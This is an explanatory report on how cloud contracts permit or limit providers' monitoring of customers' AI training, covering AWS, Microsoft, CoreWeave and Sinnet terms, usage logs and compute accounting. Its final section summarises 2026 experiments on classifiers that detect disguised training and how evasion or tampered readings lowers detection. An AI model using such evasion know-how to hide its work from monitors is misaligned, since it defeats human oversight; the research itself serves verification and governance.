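# Cloud terms of service as a legal basis for monitoring customers' AI training

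## What is a cloud contract, and who can see what when a model is trained on rented computers?

A cloud provider builds data centres and rents out the computers in them over a network, to customers ranging from students to banks and governments. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Few developers can afford to buy that many, so much AI training happens on rented machines. Each rental has a contract that restricts what the customer may do with the machines. The contract also affects what the provider may find out about the customer's work, sometimes only because it doesn't mention the subject.

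Policy researchers are interested in these contracts because the provider is closer to the customer's work than any government is. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that cloud providers could act as intermediaries for AI regulation, much as banks do for anti-money-laundering rules. The paper is mostly about duties that the law might place on providers. The contracts raise the narrower question of how much monitoring a provider could do under the permissions its customers have already given.

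### What a customer rents

AI models are trained on chips called AI accelerators, which do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A node is a single computer containing one or more accelerators, and a cluster is many nodes connected by a fast network. A training job uses a cluster to produce or modify an AI model. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the clusters used for the most advanced models already had up to tens of thousands of accelerators.

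In the most basic kind of cloud service, called infrastructure as a service, the customer rents raw machines. The provider secures the building, maintains the hardware, runs the network and keeps customers isolated from one another. The customer is responsible for everything else, including the training code, the data and which employees may log in. The provider can do its job without reading any of this.

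In a managed AI service, the provider runs the software as well as the machines. A customer might hand over a data set and get back a modified model, or send questions to a model the provider already runs. Either way, the customer's material passes through the provider's own programs, and the provider could check it automatically if the contract allows it. Evidence that a provider screens questions sent to its hosted model therefore does not show that it can see into a training job on raw machines.

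Some AI developers own their data centres. Heim and colleagues want regulation to cover those companies too, so that none can avoid it by calling its computing "internal". Cloud terms of service can't cover this computing because there is no outside provider for the developer to contract with.

### The documents that make up the contract

A cloud provider's "terms of service" are usually a bundle of documents. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business and one of the largest providers, the main document is the customer agreement, last revised on 1 June 2026 (AWS, 2026). It takes effect when the customer clicks "I Accept" or first uses any service, whichever comes first. Published take-it-or-leave-it terms like these are called standard terms.

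The AWS customer agreement incorporates several other documents, which AWS's *Legal* page briefly describes. The acceptable-use policy lists prohibited uses. The service terms add rules for particular products, so a managed AI service can have conditions that a plain rented machine lacks. The privacy notice covers what AWS does with information about the customer. If these documents conflict, the customer agreement prevails over the acceptable-use policy and the privacy notice, but the service terms prevail over the customer agreement. Someone who reads only the customer agreement can therefore be wrong about the rules for a particular product.

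Providers also offer a data-processing addendum, which AWS does not include in that list. It covers personal data, meaning data about identifiable people, and the duties that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) place on a company handling such data for someone else. The addendum matters for a training job when the training data contains, for example, medical records or private messages. It matters much less for records of how many chips a company rented because, as Heim and colleagues point out, the GDPR protects individuals and typically puts fewer limits on data about companies.

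Large customers often have a negotiated agreement instead, which can override the standard terms. According to CloudPundit's *Are B2B cloud service agreements safe?* (January 2021), written by an industry analyst with twenty years of experience reading such contracts, negotiated agreements usually start from more generous terms, and bigger deals give customers more bargaining power. Providers won't negotiate the acceptable-use policy, but a customer in a grey area can get the provider's interpretation of it in writing. Some companies spend heavily for months or years under standard terms they accepted with a click, so a customer's size is an imperfect guide to which kind of contract it has.

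Standard terms are also easy to change. AWS may modify its agreement, including its policies, by posting a new version on its website, and customers accept the new version by continuing to use the service. A provider could therefore add a monitoring clause to its standard terms without asking each customer to sign.

### Three layers of information and four powers

Arguments about whether a provider "can see" a training job tend to run together several kinds of information. It helps to separate three.

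Account information identifies the customer and lets the provider send a bill: names, addresses, contacts and payment details. Usage records are the data the provider logs in running and billing for the service, such as chips rented, hours, power and network traffic. Customer content is the data, code and models that the customer puts on the service or produces with it. Heim and colleagues use a finer scheme of five categories, drawn from interviews and from the privacy policies of large and small providers. Most of their scheme fits within these three categories. Their billing data, cluster data (power draw, traffic between nodes) and node data (how hard each chip is working) are all usage records, and their "workload-level" data (code, training data and settings) is customer content. They found that providers widely hold everything up to the cluster level and that some also collect node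 data. Providers typically cannot retain or inspect code and training data, by design.

The AWS customer agreement defines two of these three layers. "Account Information" is what the customer supplies when creating or administering the account. "Your Content" is whatever the customer or its end users (people who use the service through the customer's account) transfer to AWS for processing, storage or hosting, plus "any computational results" they derive from that material. A trained model is a computational result, so it belongs to the protected layer along with its training data. The agreement has no defined term for the third layer, usage records, though AWS needs them to calculate monthly bills.

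The layers are not fully separate. Heim and colleagues warn that some technical measurements could expose details of a customer's data, even though they are not content. A record of how heavily ten thousand chips are being used contains nothing about any particular document in the training set, but it may reveal something about the model's design.

What a provider may do with information, or about it, comes down to four powers:

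- looking at customer content;
- recording usage;
- stopping the service;
- telling someone outside the contract.

A provider can hold one of these without the others. AWS promises not to access or use customer content except as necessary to maintain or provide the services or to comply with the law. It also promises not to disclose that content to any government or third party unless the law or a binding order requires it. Yet it may suspend a customer if, among other reasons, it reasonably determines that the customer's use is a security risk, and it does not need to have read the customer's files to do so.

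Heim and colleagues divide the subject differently, into security, record keeping, verification and enforcement, and treat reporting to governments separately. Their "verification" ranges from checking a customer's identity, to inferring from usage records what kind of job is running, to examining code and data. That grouping makes sense as engineering, but in a contract, examining code and data needs a permission that the other two steps may not, which is a good reason to treat looking and recording separately.

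### From sign-up to a running training job

Suppose a start-up wants to train a language model on raw machines. To open an account with AWS, it needs a valid email address and a valid form of payment. By accepting the agreement, it also declares that neither it nor anyone who owns or controls it is on a sanctions list. The provider then has a name, a billing address, a card number and the start-up's own declaration about sanctions. CloudPundit describes the checking of click-through customers as "zero or minimal", and Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake much of this information. A know-your-customer check would go much further, because the provider would verify who the customer is and who ultimately owns it.

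The start-up then asks for 2,000 accelerators on a fast network for 60 days. It cannot easily disguise the size of the order, because the provider has to supply the machines. A student project does not need that many linked accelerators. An order this large may also bring in a sales team. For customers on negotiated agreements, according to CloudPundit, that team has probably already worked out the customer's business model to judge how much it might spend. The provider may therefore know quite well what the chips are for because its sales team asked.

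Next the start-up uploads its training data and code. The provider can record how much data arrived, when, and in which region the start-up chose to store it, but those records do not show whether the files hold novels or genetic sequences. The agreement makes the start-up responsible for securing its own content, and AWS suggests encryption as one way to do so. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated even while the chips are working on it, can further limit what the provider sees.

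Once the job starts, power consumption rises and stays high. The nodes exchange data in regular patterns, while traffic to the outside internet stays low. Heim and colleagues expected large training jobs to have roughly this profile, and the six commercial providers they interviewed said that they often collect such measurements already, to understand customers' jobs and tune the service. Inferring the kind of job from usage records is called workload classification. A customer with a reason to hide can try to disguise the job, though this would probably slow it down.

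Then there is the bill. The usual measure of a training job's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and the rental sets a ceiling on it. Suppose each accelerator can do at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so

2,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 5.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

This total is the most computation any single job on those machines could have used in those 60 days. Real jobs fall well short of the theoretical peak, so the true figure is lower. The provider cannot tell from the total whether the start-up trained one big model, trained ten smaller ones, or spent half the time answering users' questions with a model it already had. Heim and colleagues, who call estimating the total this way "compute accounting", therefore pair it with workload classification.

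When training ends, the finished model sits on the provider's disks. The provider knows roughly how much computing the training took and who paid for it, but not what the model can do, what data it was trained on or whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities. If the start-up offers the model to the public from the same machines, the provider will see traffic from end users it has never dealt with. Under the AWS agreement, the start-up is responsible for what those users do.

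The start-up had little bargaining power, and what it had came from its size. If it had used a managed training service instead, the provider's own software would have handled the data and the model from the first upload.

### What treaty verification would want to know

Treaty verification means checking whether the parties to an international agreement, and the firms under them, keep to it. If an agreement limited large training jobs, a verification body would first want to know that a job took place, who ran it, where, and how many FLOP it used. It would also need to tell training apart from the everyday running of a finished model. These facts lie in account information and usage records, most of which providers have. A stricter agreement might also depend on the type of training data or on whether the developer carried out particular safety tests. Those facts lie in customer content,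 and Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could not establish them without directly observing code and data. Lawyers have also been drafting in this area. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier AI development can take a form that outsiders can verify and audit.

No AI treaty that provides for inspections is in force as of early December 2026. The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding AI treaty and counted 21 signatories in June. It can take effect no sooner than three months after five parties have ratified it, including three Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty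 for Signatures*. Only the European Union had ratified it by late October, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, so it cannot take effect before February 2027.

Two agreements between the United States and China on AI, as reported, include no right to inspect anything. In September, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November, according to the US treasury secretary, their leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Even within the United States, the safety accord that AI company heads reached with President Trump in September provides only for voluntary independent audits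 (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

Where no law compels access, monitoring depends mainly on consent, which millions of customers have already given in some form by accepting a cloud contract. The provider has access to the data centre and holds the records. AWS uses largely the same agreement around the world, so one change of wording could reach customers in many countries at once. The customer's country determines which Amazon company is the other party and which law governs, and neither has to be local. A customer in South Korea, for example, contracts with a Korean company but under the law of Washington State. However, customers gave their consent to the provider, for the provider's own purposes. Apart from an exception for indemnities, the AWS agreement gives no rights to anyone who is not a party to it, so a verification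 body could not enforce it.

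## What do standard cloud terms let a provider inspect?

A cloud provider promises to leave customer content alone, but it also reserves the right to act against customers who misuse its machines. These terms can conflict, and whether the provider may open a customer's training data or partly trained model depends on how the two fit together, which varies by provider.

AWS's confidentiality promise is in its customer agreement. Its rules on misuse are mostly in the acceptable-use policy, last changed in July 2021 (AWS, 2021), and in the service terms, which also contain some general rules (AWS, 2026). The service terms change much more often. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, recorded changes to them every month from May to October 2026.

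Microsoft's product terms list the forbidden uses, and a separate data protection addendum, which Microsoft (2026) last updated in November, covers what the company does with customer data. The *Terms of Service* (2022) of CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI accelerators, contain both a confidentiality promise and a broad right to read. In Beijing, AWS customers deal with Beijing Sinnet Technology, the Chinese company that operates the service there. Sinnet's *Acceptable Use Policy for Amazon Web Services (Beijing Region)* (2022) and the service terms that Sinnet (2026) updated in June follow Amazon's wording closely, with additions from Chinese law.

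| Provider | Documents and dates | May it look at customer content? | For what purposes? | On what trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Customer agreement, 1 June 2026; acceptable-use policy, 1 July 2021; service terms, 11 May 2026 | Only by exception | Maintaining or providing the services; complying with the law or a binding order | Necessity for one of those purposes. A suspected violation lets AWS "investigate", by unstated means |
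| Microsoft | Product terms, as they stood in July 2026; data protection addendum, November 2026 | Yes, for certain purposes | Providing the service and running Microsoft's business; on its AI services, also detecting violations | None for the automated checks on AI services |
| CoreWeave | Terms of service, 30 June 2022 | Yes, on the more natural reading | Enforcing the terms, answering legal requests, security, customer support, protecting people and property | CoreWeave's reasonable belief that access is necessary |
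| Sinnet | Acceptable-use policy, 5 December 2022; service terms, 15 June 2026 | No express right in the policy or the general service terms | Investigating violations, including violations of Chinese content rules | A suspected violation |

### May AWS open the files of a customer it suspects?

Suppose someone tells AWS that a customer is using rented accelerators to train a model that writes malware. The training code and the partly trained model are on AWS's disks. The acceptable-use policy says AWS may "investigate any suspected violation". But under the confidentiality promise in section 1.4 of the customer agreement, AWS may access customer content only "as necessary to maintain or provide the Services" or to comply with the law or a binding order. Those exceptions do not mention investigations. Under section 11.2, the customer agreement prevails wherever the two documents are inconsistent.

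AWS could argue that it may look at customers' content because the clauses aren't "inconsistent", and their ranking matters only if they are. On this argument, looking into abuse is part of maintaining the service, because a service can't run properly while criminals use it to attack other people's computers. The customer agreement supports this a little by defining "Services" as everything that AWS makes available, so protecting other customers would count as maintaining the Services too. AWS may also remove content that it "reasonably" believes to be illegal or in breach of a material term, and it is hard to form a reasonable belief about a file without being allowed to open it.

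However, AWS can investigate without opening files, by checking account information and usage records, following up complaints from outsiders, and questioning the customer. Section 1.3 of the service terms requires the customer to supply "information or other materials related to Your Content" that AWS reasonably requests to verify compliance. The test in section 1.4 is necessity, and AWS will seldom need to look at files if it can ask the customer about them. If the clauses conflict, the customer agreement takes precedence under section 11.2.

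Other AWS clauses also favour the narrower reading, because AWS usually writes an explicit permission when it wants to keep or use content. Customers who use the malware scanner in GuardDuty, a threat-detection product, "agree and instruct" that AWS may store the malicious files it finds and use them to improve its security products. The terms for Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using ready-made AI models, expressly allow automated screening for abuse. These clauses would be largely redundant if a general right to investigate already covered content. An older agreement, included in a 2017 filing with the US securities regulator, tied AWS's investigation of violations to "Service Attributes", a category separate from customer content.

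One phrase in the Bedrock clause could support a right to inspect rented machines. AWS says it screens prompts "as part of providing the Service", which is close to the wording of the exception in section 1.4. If screening prompts is part of providing Bedrock, AWS could argue that inspecting disks is part of providing machines. However, the clause does not cover rented machines.

On balance the narrow reading is stronger, mainly because it gives effect to both clauses. Under the broad reading, AWS's promise not to access content would lapse whenever AWS suspected a violation. The narrow reading still allows some inspection. If a customer's program were attacking AWS's own network, opening the program might well be necessary to maintain the Services. But a training job rarely threatens the machines it runs on, even if the finished model is malicious. In the malware example, then, AWS could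 study the usage records, question the customer and perhaps cut off the service, but it should not open the model.

Courts may never rule on this, because customers of Amazon Web Services, Inc., which contracts with customers in the United States and many other countries, must take most disputes to arbitration. The agreement also limits the compensation available to a customer who proved that AWS had carried out a forbidden inspection. It excludes liability for lost profits and for the value of the customer's content, and caps most other liability at what the customer paid for the service in question over the previous 12 months. Those limits do not protect AWS from EU customers' claims for wilful misconduct, which might well include a deliberate forbidden inspection.

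For many rented machines, the choice between the two readings of section 1.4 makes little practical difference. AWS builds these machines on the Nitro System, its platform for isolating customers from one another and from AWS staff. In section 96 of the service terms, AWS states that its personnel have no technical means of reading customer content on these machines or on the encrypted disks attached to them. According to AWS's technical documentation, even its most privileged operators cannot get around these restrictions. ConductAtlas's summary of the October 2026 service terms still includes the section 96 promise. However, section 96 does not mention Amazon S3, the storage service where a customer might keep its data sets and finished models. The customer depends on section 1.4 to protect those files, so the choice of reading matters most for them.

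### Asking instead of looking

AWS's right to request information from customers may be more useful for monitoring training jobs than any right to inspect the jobs directly. Section 1.3 lets AWS make such a request without suspecting a violation, as long as the request is reasonable and serves to verify compliance with the agreement. The section is part of the service terms, so it also takes precedence over the customer agreement. AWS could arguably send a short questionnaire to every customer that rents more than 1,000 accelerators.

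Section 1.3 lets AWS verify only "compliance with the Agreement". AWS could not use it to find out how large a model is or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities, because the agreement has no rules about either. It could ask whether the training data was stolen, because the policy forbids violating the rights of others, but a customer might lie. Section 1.5 requires everything a customer submits through the AWS website, including requests for higher usage limits, to be accurate and complete. A false answer there would breach the contract, but AWS could act on the breach only after discovering the lie.

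AWS may also read some of what customers write. Under section 1.21, customer content does not include the names and tags that customers attach to their machines, or access rules and similar settings. The confidentiality promise therefore does not cover a cluster label such as "protein-model-run-7". AWS advises customers to keep confidential information out of such labels.

### CoreWeave, Microsoft and Sinnet

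CoreWeave's terms raise the same problem as Amazon's but, unlike Amazon's, probably let the provider read customer data to investigate potential violations. CoreWeave promises to access customer data only in accordance with its current privacy policy. But it also reserves the right to "access, read, preserve, and disclose any information" that it reasonably believes necessary for purposes that include investigating potential violations. A customer could object that "Customer Data" is a defined term and that CoreWeave would have used it here if it had meant it. That is a fair point, but "any information" is hard to read as excluding customer data, and "read" suggests that the clause covers more than billing records.

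Another listed purpose is protecting public safety. The AWS and Microsoft terms discussed here contain no such ground for inspection. If CoreWeave reasonably believed that a customer was training a model to help make a biological weapon, it could rely on this clause without first deciding which forbidden use the training fell under. The clause does not require CoreWeave to look for such customers, and no cloud provider is publicly known to examine the models its customers train.

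Microsoft's acceptable-use list comes with a right to suspend service but no stated right to investigate. Microsoft's data protection addendum prevails over its product terms if they conflict, whereas at AWS the service terms rank above the privacy document. In a summary of the addendum, Microsoft says it processes customer data to provide its products on the customer's documented instructions and for "business operations", and it sums up these purposes as delivery, troubleshooting, maintenance and improvement. The summary does not mention policing customers, but it is too short to settle whether the addendum allows it. Microsoft also fixes a subscription's terms when the customer buys or renews it, so a new monitoring clause would mostly reach existing subscribers at renewal. At AWS, new terms take effect on posting.

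Sinnet copied Amazon's investigation clause almost word for word, along with the customer's duty to provide information on request. Sinnet may investigate much more than Amazon may, because its list of forbidden content is longer.

### Forbidden uses and a dangerous training job

The acceptable-use policy of AWS has six bans. Customers may not use the services, or help or allow others to use them, for:

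- illegal or fraudulent activity;
- violating other people's rights;
- threatening, inciting, promoting or actively encouraging serious harm, such as violence or terrorism;
- content or activity that promotes the sexual exploitation or abuse of children;
- violating the security, integrity or availability of computers, software or networks;
- sending spam.

None of these bans depends on the size of the model, so a customer could train the largest model ever on AWS without breaching any of them. Microsoft's and Sinnet's lists have no size limit either.

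Danger is harder to assess. A developer's model might turn out to be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. The developer has not threatened or incited anyone, and training a model is not "actively encouraging" harm in any ordinary sense. If the developer advertised the model to terrorists, the breach would be the advertising. The developer might therefore store the model on AWS for months without breaking any rule.

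A model built for hacking is a closer case. The policy forbids using AWS to violate the security of a computer system. Training a model to find weaknesses in software does not by itself break into anything, and security companies do it for defence. Using AWS to run the finished model against someone's bank would plainly breach the ban. It is less clear whether the ban would apply if the developer downloaded the model and attacked from its own machines. The words about helping others cover only help in using *the services*, so the developer could argue that they don't cover an attack launched from elsewhere. AWS could reply that the developer trained the model on AWS in order to violate security, but that argument depends on the developer's intention, which AWS would have trouble proving from usage records.

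Some training jobs violate the bans because of the data they use. Training on images of child sexual abuse breaches several bans, and training on stolen medical records would violate the patients' rights. It is less clear whether training on copyrighted books breaches a ban, because that depends on whether the training infringes copyright where it takes place.

Microsoft forbids use where failure of the service could cause death, serious injury or severe damage, unless the customer follows certain precautions. The rule is aimed at customers who, for example, run hospital equipment on a cloud that might go down. It doesn't cover a model that is dangerous because it works well. Microsoft also forbids customers to "replicate product functionality".

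The rules that do mention AI training mostly protect the provider's own products. AWS generally bars customers from using its hosted AI services to generate content for the express purpose of training another model. Microsoft, with some exceptions, bars them from generating training data for models that would do much the same job as its own AI services. Another policy, from AWS (2025), bans intentional disinformation and unauthorised impersonation, among other things, but it applies only to AI services that AWS provides, so it does not cover a customer who trains a voice-cloning model with its own software on plain rented machines.

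The closest precedent for a rule on training is the ban on mining cryptocurrency, in which computers earn digital currency by performing huge numbers of calculations. Microsoft bans mining, as does AWS in its service terms. The ban covers a kind of computation, whatever the customer's purpose. In August 2025, AWS (2025) still allowed mining with its "prior written approval", but by May 2026 it had removed that exception. A rule against training above a certain number of FLOP without approval could use nearly the same wording as the 2025 terms. If the contract included that rule, section 1.3 would allow AWS to ask customers whether they were complying.

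### What counts as illegal activity?

A new law can widen the ban on illegal activity without any change to the contract. If a country made it a crime to train very large models without a licence, an unlicensed job there would breach the acceptable-use policy on the day the law took effect. AWS's confidentiality promise has an exception for complying with the law, so a statute that required providers to inspect training jobs would immediately give AWS the permission it now lacks under the contract.

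Without such a law, the ban does not help much. Treaties mainly bind states, so a company that exceeds a treaty's limits has usually done nothing illegal unless a country has put those limits into domestic law. Breaking a voluntary safety commitment isn't normally illegal either. The timing of a legal duty may also matter. If a developer had to notify a regulator before training, training without notice would arguably be an illegal use of the machines. But if the developer only had to publish a safety report afterwards, the training would have been lawful, and failing to publish would not be a misuse of AWS.

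It's also unclear whose law counts. AWS's acceptable-use policy bans illegal activity without naming a country, while the customer agreement refers to "any applicable law". If a Brazilian company trained a model in a Swedish data centre for users in India, the job might be legal in one of those countries and illegal in another. The agreement is more definite about trade, requiring both parties to obey the sanctions and export-control laws that apply to them, including those that apply to a US company.

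Sinnet's policy forbids whatever Chinese law forbids, with examples such as endangering national security, harming the honour of the nation and spreading rumours. A final clause on content extends the ban to anything prohibited by administrative orders or "policies promulgated from time to time". The Chinese authorities could therefore widen the ban by issuing a policy, without a new law or any change to Sinnet's terms. A training set copied from the open internet would almost certainly contain something prohibited, so a provider looking for a breach could probably find one.

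Under Sinnet's service terms, customers who offer generative AI in China must also complete the security assessments and official filings required by Chinese law. The duty applies to providing an AI application, technology or service, so training a model that never leaves the company does not appear to trigger it.

### How providers screen managed AI services

Providers of managed AI services already check the prompts that customers send. A clause in Microsoft's terms lets the company run "automated classifiers", programs that sort material into categories such as harmful and harmless, to detect violations of its acceptable-use policy and its AI code of conduct. Microsoft does not need to suspect anyone first. The clause sets no retention period and offers no opt-out.

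In April 2026, AWS's support article *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* said that Bedrock did not store customers' prompts or the models' answers. AWS amended its service terms on 1 June. According to the before-and-after text that ConductAtlas (2026) published, Bedrock may now store prompts and answers for up to 30 days, for the "sole purpose" of detecting violations of AWS's terms or those of the company that supplies the model.

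In the same month, the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5. Securosis, a security research firm, pointed out that customers could use it on Bedrock only if they let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and subject them to human review. According to the November 2026 version of AWS's *Data retention* page, AWS now reviews the content itself and no longer passes it to Anthropic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page lists the rules for each model as of October.

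| Models on Bedrock | What AWS stores for abuse detection | Who may check it | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | Software and AWS staff | Zero retention for customers who qualify for a special programme |
| OpenAI models, except four open-weight ones | Prompts and outputs that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | Software | Eligible customers can request zero retention |
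| Models that permit zero retention, such as Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody | Not needed |

Apparent images of child sexual abuse are a separate case, which AWS may store, review and report to the authorities.

Customers have to opt in to the Fable arrangement. Bedrock blocks these models until the customer changes a setting to allow review, which also instructs AWS to keep the customer's content. A company can stop its employees from turning the setting on. For most customers, then, opting out means using another model. The special programme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, may be only a temporary alternative. In October, AWS planned to end the programme's zero retention after 31 December 2026 and to let members keep the stored material in their own storage, under their own encryption keys.

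This consent is much more specific than agreeing to a clause about investigating suspected violations. The customer knows which content AWS will keep, for how long and why, and has to agree before using the model. A provider could attach a similar condition to very large clusters. But the pressure for review on Bedrock came from outside AWS, which describes human review as a condition that some model suppliers set for access to their models. Anthropic, for example, has reasons to care how people use Claude. When a customer trains its own model on rented machines, no outside supplier has a similar stake in the job.

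Even on Bedrock, the screening covers prompts and answers. Customers can also adapt some hosted models with their own data, which is a small training job. AWS promises not to access or use the resulting model except to maintain or provide Bedrock or to comply with the law, much as it promises for other customer content. Screening could still expose a developer who sends a hosted model millions of questions to train a rival model on the answers. This probably breaks the rule against generating training data, and the prompts would contain evidence of it. However, the developer could train the rival model on ordinary machines rented from AWS, where this screening does not apply.

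## What may a provider log, and what do the logs show about a training job?

Training on ordinary rented machines avoids the screening that providers apply to hosted models, but it still leaves usage records. Cloud contracts limit what a provider may do with these records far less than they limit its access to the customer's files.

### How contracts treat usage records

Under the AWS customer agreement, usage records are neither account information nor customer content. Customers don't supply readings of their own power consumption, so these are not account information. The record that a cluster ran for 90 days is not content, because AWS itself produces it. A customer might point out that the definition of content includes "computational results", but those are results that the customer or its end users derive from their own material. No other clause deals with usage records, so AWS needs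 no special permission to keep them.

AWS's *Privacy Notice* (2026) lists "offering usage", API calls (the commands that a customer's software sends to AWS) and "other logs" among the information that AWS collects automatically. AWS may use this information to provide, measure and improve its services, process payments, market its products, prevent fraud and abuse, and meet legal obligations. However, the notice covers only personal information, such as a log entry showing which employee started a cluster. The power draw of 1,000 chips rented by a company probably isn't personal information, in which case the notice's list of purposes doesn't restrict what AWS does with it.

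Google Cloud's *Cloud Privacy Notice*, in the version effective 8 April 2026, calls such records "Service Data", but again limits the term to personal information. The term covers payments, the settings of rented machines and technical details of usage. The permitted purposes resemble Amazon's, though customers who sign a separate addendum get a different list. Google also states that it uses algorithms to recognise patterns in Service Data. Workload classification is a kind of pattern recognition, so Google has told customers about the general technique, but not about this use of it.

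Google deletes or anonymises most Service Data within 180 days but typically keeps payment records for at least five years. An inspector who arrived a year after a training job might therefore find payment records but no technical logs. Google keeps some records longer when it needs them to investigate violations of its agreements.

CoreWeave's rules seem to depend on the customer. The purposes listed in its *Privacy Policy* include analysing how customers use its services, monitoring usage trends and developing new products. *Common use of Aggregate Statistics Clause in Contracts*, from Law Insider's online collection of contract clauses, reproduces two very different CoreWeave clauses. The broad one lets CoreWeave monitor the customer's use, compile performance data and "meta-data" from its logs, and use them for internal business purposes. CoreWeave owns the resulting statistics, which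 must not include the customer's data.

The narrow clause, which Law Insider found in three contracts, lets CoreWeave compile such statistics only about its own performance, such as uptime, response times and how much of its capacity is in use. The statistics must not be detailed enough to reveal the customer's data or confidential information. A provider bound by this clause could hardly run a classifier to find out whether its customer was training a model. Some customers evidently considered usage records sensitive enough to negotiate over.

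### Monitoring on behalf of an outsider

Suppose a provider wanted to use its logs to check whether customers were respecting a treaty's limit on large training jobs. It would already have many of the records, because it needs them for billing, security and deciding how many machines to buy. The question is whether it may also use them to check compliance.

Abuse prevention is the most promising of the listed purposes. AWS uses personal information to detect abuse and protect its customers, itself "and others", and Google Cloud expressly includes harm to the public. A provider could argue that an oversized training job endangers the public, though it would be odd to call a job abuse if it breaks no law or contract term. The argument would be much stronger if the provider first banned such jobs in its acceptable-use policy, because it would then be enforcing its own rules.

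Providers could rely on the legal-obligations purpose if their country required them to monitor training. A request from a verification body would not be enough without such a law. CoreWeave's broad clause doesn't cover such a request either, because checking compliance for an international organisation is not an *internal* business purpose.

Where the logs contain no personal information, AWS's list of purposes probably doesn't apply, in which case its standard terms neither authorise nor forbid the monitoring. Heim and colleagues wrote that a provider measuring its customers' computing in detail would have to explain in its terms of service how it collects, stores and uses the measurements.

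A provider can add such an explanation to its standard terms quite easily. However, AWS promises not to make its policies materially less protective of personal information it has already collected without informing affected customers and giving them a choice. A new monitoring purpose would therefore work best for records collected after the change. Permission to analyse the logs also would not by itself allow the provider to share the results with anyone else.

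### What Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024

Heim and colleagues argued in March 2024 that providers could learn the type and size of a large job mostly from data they already had. Billing records are the most trustworthy of these data because a customer can hardly alter the provider's record of which machines it rented and for how long.

One method of workload classification first uses order size to rule out nearly all customers, since very few rent tens of thousands of linked chips. The provider asks each remaining customer to declare what the job is. It then checks the declaration with a classifier, a program trained on examples to recognize different jobs from their logs. To get the examples, the provider runs or simulates known jobs on each type of large cluster it rents out. If the classifier's result is inconclusive, staff follow up.

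At the time, there was little evidence of how well classifiers could identify AI jobs. Researchers had trained classifiers on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which holds records of more than 3,000 jobs, and reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues warned that studies like this mostly used jobs that the researchers had run themselves, on few types of hardware. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

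Compute accounting can be theoretical or empirical. The theoretical version uses billing records alone to calculate a ceiling on compute, as was done earlier for the start-up. The empirical version uses measurements, such as the number of instructions each chip has executed, the data flowing through its memory, or its power draw. Power draw is the roughest of these because it doesn't rise in proportion to the computing done.

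Heim and colleagues wanted providers to estimate the speed of computing as well as the total amount. A customer could start training a model with one provider and continue with another, keeping the total at each below a legal threshold. Each provider would still see computing at the speed of a very large job.

The most intrusive check they described, "detailed workload verification", would establish whether a developer used a particular data set or ran a particular safety test. They rejected the simplest method, letting the provider read the code and data. They hoped instead that confidential computing would let a customer prove a single fact about a job while keeping everything else secret, but nobody had yet fully validated this in commercial use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper on the same problem, suggested building meters into the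 chips so that an outsider could be more confident that the readings came from the right hardware.

### Experiments in 2026

Three experiments published between June and October 2026 provide much better evidence on classification, partly because the researchers also tried to disguise training as other work.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) sampled once a second nine readings that Nvidia chips provide as standard, including power, temperature and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one chip and sampled the current 10 million times a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole data centre.

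| Experiment | Tested on | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, with at most 8 chips per run | 98.2% accuracy at telling training from other work; about 3% of other work mislabelled as training | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of five seconds each, all from one Nvidia H200 | 97% accuracy at separating training, running a finished model, and non-AI work | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule aimed at this disguise |
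| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with 1% false alarms | As little as 27% detected in a five-minute recording; at least 87% over a day |

Rahman and Tajdari's method is the most practical for a cloud provider. Collecting the readings requires almost no resources, and the classifier does not access the customer's code or data. They considered, among other situations, a cloud customer hiding its training from the provider. Detection rates were lowest in tests where the evader had studied the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier, which few customers could do.

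The tests covered no more than 8 chips at a time, and a large job uses thousands. That may matter less than it seems, because disguised training was easier to detect when it ran across several chips. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, helped by the distinctive traffic between chips. A more serious weakness is that the method works only if the readings are genuine. A customer who rents a bare machine and installs its own operating system may be able to interfere with them.

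False alarms would also be a problem. At a 3% error rate, the classifier would flag about 30 of every 1,000 jobs that were not training. Rahman and Tajdari note that a provider can raise the confidence threshold for flagging a job. The classifier would then miss more real training.

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe doesn't depend on software that anyone could tamper with. Disguising the training also slowed it by 28–69%, which would be expensive on a big cluster. But they tested only one chip, on models of at most 21 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). A provider would also have to install the probes on its machines.

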